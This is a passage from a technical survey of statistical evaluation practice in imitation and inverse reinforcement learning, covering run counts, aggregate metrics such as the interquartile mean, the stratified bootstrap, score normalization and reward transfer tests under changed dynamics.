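They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first five seeds, but the interval can still be too wide after it stops shrinking quickly. If these are ordinary t intervals, a half-width of 22% at five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. Detecting a 10% difference between two algorithms would then take about 50 runs of each.

Individual tasks also varied widely around the average. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three runs therefore doesn't prove that a task is stable.

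In imitation learning, *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained 50 robot policies to predict demonstrated actions on 23 simulated household tasks, with two seeds for each of 25 combinations of network size and amount of data. The success rates of the two seeds differed by 1.3 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.1 to 4.0 points. The average difference was largest with the least data, at 2.3 points with 50 demonstrations per task and 0.9 with 2,900.

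Pooling all 25 pairs gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. By the formula, detecting a one-point improvement would take about 23 runs per method, while three would be enough for a five-point improvement. These scores are averages over 23 tasks, so results on any single task probably vary more.

Yang and colleagues also tested the same trained policies repeatedly, and their results show the danger of relying on one policy. In one setting, three complete evaluations of the first policy gave a success rate of 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The policy from the second seed scored 50.0%, which is 1.5 points lower, or about five times that standard deviation.

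Prediction error varied less than success rate. In one pair, the errors on held-out demonstrations were 0.109 and 0.110, but the success rates were 55.7% and 52.2%. An experimenter who checks only that prediction error is stable could greatly underestimate how much the robot's performance varies.

### When are a few runs enough?

Few of these concerns apply to the largest gaps in the literature. With four subsampled trajectories on HalfCheetah, Ho and Ermon reported scores of −0.04 for BC and 1.01 for GAIL. If σ is 0.2, three runs per method are enough to detect that gap. Henderson and colleagues likewise found that a few runs were enough to detect a 25% improvement for stable combinations of algorithm and environment, such as TRPO on Hopper.

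When two methods perform very differently, telling them apart also takes fewer assumptions about how scores vary. Suppose each method has four runs, and every run of one beats every run of the other. There are 70 ways to assign the eight scores to the two methods, and only two of them separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, whatever the distribution of scores. With three runs each, it is 2/20, or 0.10, so a fourth run is worth having.

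A replication by another group can also make up for missing runs. Ho and Ermon found a large gap on Humanoid, but this would be weak evidence alone because they did not repeat the training runs. Hussenot and colleagues later found a gap of similar size on the same task with five seeds for every configuration, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

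## How should scores from different tasks be combined?

Most imitation papers test several tasks and combine the results into one score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how reliable these scores are and proposed better ones. They experimented on agents trained with a known reward, but imitation researchers have since adopted the same tools.

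### What went wrong on Atari 100k

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent may practice for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. They usually averaged the runs within each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. This median is a *point estimate*, a single number that doesn't show how much the result would change with new runs.

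Agarwal and colleagues measured that change by running five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drawing a few of those runs at random, as if each draw were a separate paper. The medians varied widely between draws. Published results had put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.

The median was also biased with few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the median with 100, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. Even a true 25% improvement took about 25 runs per game to detect reliably with the median, and a 10% improvement took 100.

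Some papers had also scored their new method more generously than the baseline. CURL's reported score was the highest of 10 evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it scored far above CURL. SUNRISE's reported scores came from the best of eight configurations for each game, with three runs of each configuration. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same selection to DER, using eight "configurations" that differed only in a dummy setting, and this alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

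Averaging over more tasks does not remove this kind of bias. If picking the luckiest configuration adds 0.05 to the score on every task, it also adds 0.05 to the mean over 26 tasks. The mean is also biased when an imitation paper chooses its method's settings separately for each task but runs BC with one fixed configuration.

### Four ways to summarize the scores

Suppose an experimenter runs a method N times on each of M tasks and normalizes the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommend four summaries of these scores.

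The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all M × N scores, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest:

IQM = (sum of the middle MN/2 scores) / (MN/2).

The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target γ, usually 1:

optimality gap = (1/MN) × sum of max(γ − x, 0) over all scores x.

Lower is better, and any score above the target counts as a shortfall of zero.

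The *probability of improvement* of method X over method Y compares every run of X with every run of Y on the same task, then averages over tasks:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) × sum over tasks of (pairs that X wins + half the ties) / N².

It ignores the size of each win.

A *performance profile* is a curve rather than a number. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of runs that score higher:

F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / MN.

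If no score is negative, the area under the whole curve equals the mean. The optimality gap is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, measured from τ = 0 to τ = γ.

### An invented example in which the summaries disagree

The scores below are invented. They describe four tasks with three runs per method.

| Task | BC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.93 |
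| 2 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.92, 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.90 |

BC is slightly better on the first three tasks and fails on the fourth. The summaries come out as follows.

| Summary | BC | Adversarial imitation | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.736 | 0.887 | adversarial imitation |
| IQM | 0.913 | 0.895 | BC |
| Optimality gap | 0.264 | 0.113 | adversarial imitation |
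| Probability of improvement over the other method | 0.67 | 0.33 | BC |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 75% | 100% | adversarial imitation |
| Share of runs above 0.9 | 58% | 25% | BC |

BC's IQM is the average of its 12 scores after the three lowest and three highest are removed. The lowest three, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, are its three runs on task 4, and the highest three are its three runs on task 1. BC's IQM is therefore its average on tasks 2 and 3, and task 4, the only task on which BC fails, has no effect on it.

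The probability of improvement includes task 4, but only as one of four tasks. BC would get the same 0.67 if it had lost that task by 0.01 instead of about 0.7. The last two rows of the table are points on the performance profiles. BC's curve is lower at 0.5 and higher at 0.9, which shows that BC is usually a little better and sometimes much worse.

The optimality gap reveals the failure only if researchers compute it correctly. *GIRL* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement learning method, defines it as 1 − IQM. In the invented example, that formula gives 0.087 for BC and 0.105 for adversarial imitation, so BC appears closer to the demonstrator.

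The pooled summaries don't show which tasks the failures came from; only a table of results by task does. If BC's three bad runs had come from three different tasks, its mean, IQM, optimality gap and performance profile would be the same, because they depend only on the list of 12 scores. But the practical advice would change. If one run in three fails on a task, an engineer can train several policies and keep one that works, but if all the runs fail, more runs with the same settings are unlikely to help.

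The locomotion results in Ho and Ermon's preprint show the same ambiguity in real data. With 25 trajectories, BC scored 0.24 on Walker and between 0.77 and 0.95 on the other three tasks. The mean is 0.70, and the IQM, which discards the highest and lowest scores, is about 0.8. Each score apparently comes from only one policy, so readers cannot tell whether the discarded Walker score reflects an unlucky run or a task that BC could not learn with that setup.

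### How the stratified bootstrap works

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every overall score. Their method, the *stratified bootstrap*, treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have occurred:

1. For each task, draw N scores at random from that task's N scores, allowing repeats.
2. Pool the M × N drawn scores and compute the summary, such as the IQM.
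3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is "stratified" because step 1 draws separately within each task. Each task keeps its share of the scores in every resample, so variation in the mix of easy and hard tasks does not widen the interval.

To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues ran DER 200 times on every game, built intervals from small samples of those runs, and counted how often the intervals contained the value computed from all 200. With 10 runs per game, the intervals had about the right coverage for both the median and the IQM. With three runs, they were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that experimenters may then have to set the nominal coverage above 95% to get actual coverage of 95%.

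Part of the reason is that resampling measures spread around the sample's own average, which always lies closer to the observed scores than the true average does. For a mean of N runs, this multiplies the estimated standard error by √((N − 1)/N), which is 0.82 for three runs, 0.89 for five and 0.95 for ten. Adding tasks doesn't correct this, because the same shortfall occurs within every task.

The test also used 26 games, so even five runs per game gave 130 scores. For a single game, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs. An imitation study with five runs on each of four tasks has only 20 scores, so its intervals may be less accurate than those on Atari.

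In the invented example, the 95% bootstrap interval for BC's IQM runs from 0.90 to 0.93. Task 4 contributes three scores to every resample, and the IQM always discards them, so the failure affects neither the estimate nor the interval. The interval for BC's mean is much wider, roughly 0.70 to 0.80, because it depends on how often the 0.40 is drawn.

### Why do many researchers prefer the interquartile mean?

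The main argument for the IQM is that a few extreme scores can dominate a mean. Agarwal and colleagues compared algorithms on the full Atari benchmark of 55 games, and two of them scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, almost as much as matching human players on every game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives the same reason for using the IQM on Atari 100k, where Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for agents and inflate the mean.

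The median also resists outliers, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it, whereas the IQM would fall sharply. For SPR, increasing the number of runs from three to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 but the expected IQM by only 0.006. Intervals for the IQM were also much narrower, so detecting a given improvement would take far fewer runs.

These are good reasons to use the IQM on a large collection of games that includes some nearly trivial and some nearly impossible ones. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* supports that use but warns against choosing the IQM simply because it needs fewer runs. In its experiments with DQN, some agents on a lunar landing task flew off and never came back, and a few on a cliff task learned to jump off immediately. Removing those runs would make the results more precise, but they would no longer describe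 how DQN actually behaves.

Several other reinforcement learning results show that the IQM can hide failed runs. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty meant to stop an agent's internal representation from collapsing when training reuses the same data many times. Across 11 control tasks with five seeds, the penalty raised the mean from 1.02 to 1.24 but the IQM only from 0.97 to 1.13. The paper attributes the gap between these gains to collapsed runs, which the IQM discards. Preventing such runs was a main purpose of the method, so the IQM understated its benefit.

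In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, one version of the new method ranked second by IQM and fifth by median because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. The paper defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance that very high or very low scores can't dominate. This is a fair defense for readers interested in typical performance, but someone who has to solve the hard mazes needs to know about the collapses.

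Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the broader objection that the IQM often removes entire tasks rather than unusual runs, and that the optimality gap ignores all improvement above a score of 1. On Atari 100k, the agent with the highest mean score, 1.46 times the human level, was the worst of those compared on the 13 games that had been hardest for earlier agents. Its average on the other 13 games was 21 times its average on these.

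They propose averaging the scores in each half and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either half is low. If a method averages 0.1 on the hard half and 10 on the easy half, its ordinary mean is 5.05 and its harmonic mean is about 0.2. However, the result depends on which agents were used to define the hard half, and the formula is not meaningful when an average is negative. BC can score below zero, as it did on HalfCheetah with four subsampled trajectories.

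The argument about outliers is weaker for imitation than for Atari. With a skilled demonstrator, a method that works usually scores close to 1, so few scores are extremely high, and the extreme scores are mostly failures. Discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores therefore removes a few ordinary successes and most of the failures.

The IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, so the number of tasks determines how many a method can fail completely without any effect on its IQM. If every task has the same number of runs, a method can fail on one task out of four, or on six games out of 26.

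Omi and colleagues' overall ranking is a larger example. They reduced each algorithm's results to one score per dataset, then took the IQM over the 57 continuous-control datasets. This discards each algorithm's 14 or so highest and lowest dataset scores, almost certainly including BC's near-zero scores on the two largest AntMaze datasets. Omi and colleagues also report the optimality gap and the score on every dataset, so readers can still find these failures.

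### Does the choice of summary change the imitation results?

When settings are chosen on the test task, the ranking in Hussenot and colleagues' comparison does not depend on the choice of summary. The figures below use each method's nine task averages because the individual runs are not available here in the same form. The IQM column drops the two highest and two lowest averages.

| Method | Mean | IQM of task averages | Optimality gap |
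|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| PWIL | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.10 |

Adversarial imitation ranks first and BC last in every column, but the gaps between methods depend on the summary. PWIL is only 0.03 behind adversarial imitation by IQM but 0.06 behind by mean, because it scored 0.27 on relocation, a task that the IQM removes. None of the three summaries shows that BC did best on that task.

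A method can also lead overall while doing worse on many individual tasks. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, the new agent had an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the agent it built on, but did better on only 15 of the 26 games. Someone who cares about one game would learn little from the overall lead.

Selecting only the best results is more misleading than trimming both ends. *RIZE* (2025) compares imitation methods on four locomotion tasks with five seeds, and its main graph plots only the top 25% of episode returns. Such a graph can show whether a method can reach the expert's level, but not how often it does. In the invented example, the top quarter of scores averages 0.96 for BC and 0.92 for adversarial imitation, which again hides the failure.

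### What does a score of 1 mean?

All these summaries use normalized scores, whose scale depends on the demonstrator. A weak demonstrator makes every method look better and gives the task more weight in the mean.

Suppose method A scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two tasks, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.5. A has the higher mean, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the second task had used a demonstrator only a quarter as far above the random policy, the same behavior would score four times as high on that task, 1.6 for A and 2.0 for B, and B would have the higher mean, by 1.30 to 1.20.

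The choice of reference score can change a task's normalized score by a factor of about four. On Orsini and colleagues' hammer task, matching the human operator gave a score of only 0.26 on the scale set by the trained agent. The probability of improvement avoids this problem because rescaling a task does not change which run scores higher.

Papers also define the demonstrator's score differently. Omi and colleagues use the average return in the dataset, so a dataset that mixes good and bad attempts sets a low standard. They estimate the random policy's score from 100 fresh trajectories. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) uses two definitions. A score of 1 means the average return in the expert dataset on four locomotion tasks, but a fixed reference score from D4RL on two robot-hand tasks. An average over all six tasks would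 mix the two scales.

The scale can become almost meaningless when the two reference scores are close together, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. A similar problem arises when researchers measure improvement relative to a baseline, as Song and colleagues do. On a simulated humanoid running task, one of their baselines had an average return of 1.2 in its standard form and 58.0 when it made 20 updates per step. Their formula turns the second result into a score of about 48, although 58.0 is a low return for this suite, where the maximum on each task is 1,000. In imitation learning, the same problem can arise when the demonstrator is barely better than random. Omi and colleagues excluded from their analysis some datasets with almost no reward.

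In imitation learning, a score above 1 does not necessarily mean that the method copied the demonstrator more faithfully. The aim is to match the demonstrator, whereas on Atari it is usually to beat the human reference. A higher return can occur because the demonstrator was poor, because the experimenter selected a lucky policy by its true return, or because the learned reward favors something that happens to raise the return, such as staying upright.

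A mean also lets a score of 1.3 on one task compensate for 0.7 on another. PWIL's 1.32 on Humanoid makes up for almost half of its shortfall on relocation, even though a faster humanoid doesn't help someone who uses a robot hand. The optimality gap doesn't let high scores offset low ones in this way. It is therefore often the better summary when the goal is to reach the demonstrator's level on every task, while the mean is better when return above that level is valuable.

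### How much can four locomotion tasks show?

The stratified bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed and resamples only the runs. Its interval shows how much the results might vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same tasks. It does not show what would happen on other tasks, which is usually what a reader wants to know. *FERPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, states explicitly that its bootstrap holds the set of environments and their weights fixed.

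Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that resamples the tasks themselves, which gave much wider intervals on Atari. In the first invented example, drawing four tasks at random from the original four, with repeats allowed, leaves out the task on which BC fails in 32% of draws, includes it once in 42%, and includes it at least twice in 26%. With two copies, half of BC's scores come from the failed task and its IQM falls to about 0.6, even though the runs are unchanged. The IQM of adversarial imitation stays between 0.85 and 0.91 whichever tasks are drawn. BC's interval of 0.90 to 0.93 was therefore accurate only for that exact set of tasks.

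Resampling cannot supply kinds of task that the experimenter never tried. The usual locomotion tasks share a simulator, a type of reward and often a training procedure for the expert, so four of them contain less information than four unrelated tasks. If the difference between two methods has a correlation of ρ between tasks, then M tasks are worth about

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four tasks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6. Nobody can measure ρ well from four tasks, but it is unlikely to be zero for robots that all have to run forward without falling.

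Papers still commonly compare methods on only a few tasks. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares a new adversarial method with BC, GAIL and one other method on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, using three seeds. The new method did about as well as the best rivals on Hopper and Walker and significantly better on Humanoid, so the evidence that it beats all of them comes from three runs on one task.

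Counting variants as separate tasks can make a sample look larger than it is. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) reports IQMs and intervals over nine locomotion tasks, which are Hopper, Walker and Ant with three data mixtures each. The variants test whether a method copes with different data, but they involve only three robots. A method that suits Hopper may gain on three of the nine tasks at once.

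*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) averages scores across each game's variants before computing the interquartile mean (IQM), so a game with ten variants counts no more than a game with two. However, this does not increase the number of games.

Unequal numbers of runs also distort the weights. If an experimenter runs BC 20 times on an unstable task and five times on each of three others, the unstable task supplies 20 of the 35 pooled scores. *FERPO* corrects for this by giving each run a weight of 1/(number of tasks × number of runs on its task). With 22 tasks, a run counts 1/220 if its task has ten runs and 1/440 if its task has 20, so each task has a total weight of 1/22. The trimming then removes a quarter of the total weight from each end instead of a quarter of the runs.

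### When to show the results for each task

Agarwal and colleagues prefer performance profiles to tables because tables become overwhelming beyond a few tasks. Imitation studies often have three to nine tasks, so this objection rarely applies. A table with one row per task, listing every run or at least the average and spread, takes little space and shows failures that an overall score can hide.

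A table of per-task scores is essential when a method fails on a quarter of the tasks or fewer, because the interquartile mean (IQM) can then exclude all the failures. It is also essential when the mean and the IQM rank different methods first, when scores exceed 1 on some tasks and fall far below 1 on others, or when the demonstrations come from different kinds of sources. With dozens of tasks, a performance profile can go in the main text and the full table in an appendix.

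The table should not apply the IQM within each task if there are only a few runs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) does this with three seeds, using the formula (0.25 × lowest + middle + 0.25 × highest) / 1.5. The middle run gets two thirds of the weight, so the result depends mostly on one policy. For BC on task 4 of the first invented example, the formula gives 0.10, while the plain average is 0.16. Printing all three scores is simpler and more informative.

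## Do the same faults affect tests under changed dynamics?

Most of the comparisons so far tested agents in the environment where the demonstrations were made. The case for reward learning is stronger when the dynamics change, because an agent can optimize the learned reward again, while a cloned policy still takes the same action in each state.

Fu and colleagues give a small example in the appendix to their AIRL paper. An agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. It returns to S from either state. The reward is 1 for visiting A and −1 for visiting B, so the expert always chooses a. If the two actions then swap effects, a cloned policy still chooses a and receives −1 on every round trip, while an agent that trains again on the true reward learns to choose b.

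The same example shows how reward learning can fail. A reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b explains the expert's behavior equally well. After the swap, an agent trained on this reward chooses a, just as the clone does. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward that stays correct under every change of dynamics must depend on the state alone.

The argument also matters outside toy problems. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that a learned reward for safety or road type can be used to plan a route to a new destination, but only if the reward captures a stable preference rather than something specific to one city, such as its congestion. A cloned policy has no learned reward to plan with. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives examples in which a clone moved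 directly to a new environment behaves almost meaninglessly, even from the same starting state.

### What did the original transfer tests compare?

Fu and colleagues ran two transfer tests with continuous control. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right at test time. In the other, the disabled-ant test, the intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs.

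| Method | Trains in the new environment? | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, moved unchanged | no | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | yes | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states only | yes | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | yes | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | yes | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | yes | −8.45 | 315.5 |

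GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories instead of single steps. Its failure here is weak evidence about transfer, because it had already done badly on the intact ant, with a return of 460.6 compared with GAIL's 1,358.7.

Fu and colleagues used a GAIL policy as the copying baseline instead of BC. The GAIL policy was a good copy of the expert, whose return on the intact ant was 1,537.9. A well-tuned BC policy would probably have failed in the same way. In the maze, every demonstration takes a route that the new wall blocks, and changing the weight decay or network size cannot supply the other route. Weak tuning of the copying baseline, the main concern on the standard benchmarks, therefore matters much less in these tests.

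Fu and colleagues also report each score as a mean over five runs with no measure of spread. They do not say whether they learned five separate rewards or retrained five policies on one reward. Retraining on one reward would leave out any variation between rewards. They chose their hyperparameters by grid search but do not report its size or whether they compared settings in the original or the changed environment. If they used the changed one, they tuned on the test itself. AIRL also had a linear reward function, while GAIL and GAN-GCL had two-layer networks. A linear function may suit the ant particularly well, since a reward for running forward depends mostly on forward speed.

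Later attempts at the same two tests had mixed results. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced another adversarial reward learner and compared it with two versions of AIRL. Its retrained policies came close to the expert's score in all five trials. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its agent solved the maze, with high variance, but could not relearn to walk from the learned reward in one version of the ant test. The paper suggests that the leg sizes in Fu and colleagues' ant may have made relearning easier.

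### An audit of five later papers

The table below shows whether five papers have the faults found in the standard comparisons. Four test learners under dynamics that differ from those of the demonstrations, and were selected to cover several kinds of copying baseline. The fifth, *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has no such test, but is included because it gives new dynamics as a reason to learn rewards and leaves AIRL out of its results. The papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each fault is.

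Two of the other papers also appear here for the first time. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a modified form of AIRL on altered mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice the usual length. A dash marks a point not checked.

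| Paper | Copying baseline | Tuning reported | Runs | Spread shown | Failed methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, 2020 | GAIL policy moved unchanged | heavy tuning of AIRL on the benchmarks, amount not stated | 3 on the benchmarks; not stated beside the transfer scores | none for the transfer scores | AIRL's rewards retrained on one benchmark task of four |
| *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024 | BC policy moved unchanged | – | 5 | – | discusses a version whose reward transfers incompletely |
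| Wu and Choudhury, 2024 | BC trained on undisturbed demonstrations | – | 5 | standard deviation | all four methods shown |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 (same dynamics) | BC and GAIL | extensive tuning of AIRL, amount not stated | 3 | ±, type not stated | AIRL left out |
| Villin and colleagues, 2026 | BC, and one robust policy from varied environments | – | 20 | – | keeps a setting in which BC did best |

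Ni and colleagues' transfer results show how reusing old scores can introduce errors. They report returns on the disabled ant of 141.1 for their method, 145.5 for a maximum-entropy method, 130.3 for AIRL, −29.9 for GAIL and 315.5 for the true reward. The figures for AIRL, GAIL and the true reward exactly match figures in Fu and colleagues' table, so they are presumably copies. But −29.9 is GAIL's score in the maze, and its score on the ant was −58.8. The error does not change the ranking, since GAIL is far behind either way.

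The mix of old and new runs matters more. Ni and colleagues used SAC for reinforcement learning, while Fu and colleagues had used TRPO. The 11-point lead over AIRL could therefore come from SAC, the new reward or chance, and with no spread reported, readers cannot tell which. The true-reward score also came from TRPO. If SAC could reach 600 on the true reward, for example, the new method would have achieved 24% of the true-reward score instead of 45%.

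Ni and colleagues' BC baseline was weak in the original environments compared with those in other studies. With 16 trajectories, it reached 16% of the expert's return on Hopper, 8% on Walker, 2% on HalfCheetah and 47% on Ant. Hussenot and colleagues' well-tuned BC had come close to the expert on almost all of these tasks with 11 trajectories. Ni and colleagues also left random noise in the policies' actions during testing, which may have hurt BC most.

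### What happens when a failed method disappears?

Zhang and colleagues say they left AIRL out of their results table because it performed poorly despite "extensive parameter tuning efforts". They note that Ni and colleagues had similar trouble. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, AIRL reached between 0% and 19% of the expert's return, depending on the task.

Leaving out a failed method is a form of selection, like reporting the best of several tries. With one demonstration, AIRL averaged 0.05 of the expert's return over Ni and colleagues' four tasks, the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.83, and one version of their own method averaged 0.90. The mean for these three reward learners is 0.59, or 0.86 without AIRL. Someone who sees only the second figure will overestimate how well an IRL method is likely to perform if they pick one and tune it.

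The omission is especially unfortunate because AIRL provides the best-known evidence that learned rewards transfer. If several groups cannot make it work even in the original environment, readers need to know why. One possible reason is the switch from TRPO to SAC, which Ni and colleagues made when they reimplemented AIRL. Zhang and colleagues also built their experiments on SAC. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that SAC-based AIRL doesn't fully separate the reward from the dynamics, and it uses PPO to learn the reward and SAC only to retrain the policy. The restriction to state-only rewards is a less likely cause, since Fu and colleagues' state-only AIRL still scored 1,089.3 on the intact ant. The `imitation` library's version of AIRL reached 0.98 of the expert's score on Ant, so the method can work there.

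Zhang and colleagues' remaining results have other problems. They trained on a single trajectory, and BC scored 20.53 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,592.63. They attribute the low score to BC's weakness with little data, but Li and colleagues' regularized BC had come close to the expert with one complete trajectory. On Ant, BC's return is 760.14 ± 0.53, a spread so small that it may not measure variation between training runs.

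Zhang and colleagues took some scores for a competing method, IQ-Learn, from its original paper. They name HalfCheetah as the task on which they could not replicate the original result, but the asterisks marking copied scores are on the other three tasks. Readers therefore can't be sure which IQ-Learn results come from new experiments.

### The reward learner gets extra practice

Transfer tests have a problem that standard comparisons don't. An agent has to optimize a learned reward to produce a policy, so the reward learner trains in the new environment, while the cloned policy is usually tested there without further training. The gap between their scores therefore reflects both the learned reward and the extra training.

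An invented example shows how to separate the two. No demonstrator acted in the new environment, so the usual normalized score has no reference there. Let 0 stand for a random policy in the new environment and 1 for an agent trained there on the true reward. Suppose the scores are:

- cloned policy, moved unchanged: 0.10
- agent trained there on a constant reward: 0.25
- agent trained there on the learned reward: 0.70

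Of the total gap of 0.60, practice without any information about the task accounts for 0.15, and the content of the learned reward accounts for 0.45.

Fu and colleagues did not test a constant reward, but their results include a rough substitute. This is AIRL with a state-action reward, which also got fresh training in the new environment but transferred badly. On the ant, this version scored 17 points above the GAIL policy, and switching to a state-only reward added another 172. In the maze, the corresponding changes were −1 and +22. Extra training alone therefore explains little of AIRL's advantage in these two tests, which is good evidence that the right kind of reward matters. However, Fu and colleagues found that the state-action reward encouraged the agent to repeat its old path, so it may have scored worse than a constant reward would have.

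The fresh training can also use recorded data. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that never practices but receives recorded transitions from both environments. The transitions from the new environment contain no rewards and need not come from an expert. One procedure estimates the reward from the old environment, then plans with it in the new one. They prefer to solve both problems together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in estimating the reward. But data from the new environment then influence the reward estimate, so a good score doesn't measure what the demonstrations alone could provide.

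A copying method can also use transitions from the new environment. For example, it could learn which action there leads to the state the expert reached next, and then take that action. A comparison that gives the new transitions only to the reward learner does not test this.

Villin and colleagues' experiment gave the reward learner an even larger advantage by letting it plan with full knowledge of each test environment. BC still did best when all the demonstrations came from one environment. Their theory explains why more data of the same kind would not have fixed this. If the expert can never reach a state under the old dynamics, demonstrations there cannot reveal that state's reward, so the learned reward for it is a guess if the new dynamics make it reachable.

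Giving neither method extra practice creates a different problem. *oIRL* (2020) tested agents in a grid where they had to pass through an opening in a row of lava. The opening was in the middle during training and on the right at test time. The paper applied the trained policies directly to the new grid, with ten runs per method. This treats imitation and reward learning equally, but it tests how well the policies generalize and never uses the learned reward.

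### Controls that separate the reward from the practice

If the reward learner receives demonstrations from several environments, BC should receive the same ones. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) proposes a test that suits this control, in which a reward learned from two ants with different pairs of disabled legs is used on an ant with a third pair disabled. The leg states differ between the ants, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso should transfer. A BC policy trained on both source ants might also learn some of what they have in common, as Villin and colleagues' robust policy appears to have done in its varied environments.

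The choice of environments can also skew the comparison. Villin and colleagues let the learner request demonstrations in the environments that would be most informative about the reward, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. If only the reward learner can choose its environments, its advantage comes partly from better demonstrations.

A clone trained on varied dynamics also needs input that identifies the current dynamics. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, point out that the states in standard robot tasks leave out information such as limb length. Two simulated ants with different limb lengths can therefore be in the same recorded state but need different actions. Experimenters can fix this by adding the missing quantities to the input or by giving the policy its recent history, from which it can infer how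 the body responds.

Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a maze benchmark in which the agent can see the walls, to test this kind of generalization. The program generates separate sets of mazes for training, tuning and testing and checks that no maze appears twice. But small mazes with different walls can still share the same path to the goal. When the start is always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right, most correct moves are "up" and "right", so a policy can do fairly well without using the wall positions. Randomizing the start and goal prevents this.

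Another control is to fine-tune the cloned policy on a few demonstrations from the new environment, so that both methods learn something about the new dynamics. The reward learner needs environment steps to do this and BC needs demonstrations, and which are easier to obtain depends on the application. Villin and colleagues consider cases where a laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. On a robot that wears out or breaks during practice, five new demonstrations may be more practical to collect than a million steps. Papers should therefore report the number of both steps and demonstrations instead of using a fixed conversion rate to declare the methods equal.

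The minimum baseline is an agent trained on a constant reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps as for the learned reward. The constant reward contains no information from the demonstrations. This control is most important where episodes can end early and an agent can score well just by staying upright, as on Hopper. If the learned reward barely beats the constant one, most of its score comes from keeping the episode going and from the training alone.

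Training on the true reward gives the ceiling if it uses the same algorithm and number of steps as training on the learned reward. With AIRL's state-action version as an approximate floor, Fu and colleagues' state-only reward achieved 98% of the possible improvement in the maze and 48% on the ant. It clearly beat the alternatives in both tests, but without the ceiling, readers couldn't tell that it missed about half the possible improvement on the ant.

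### A fair design and its cost

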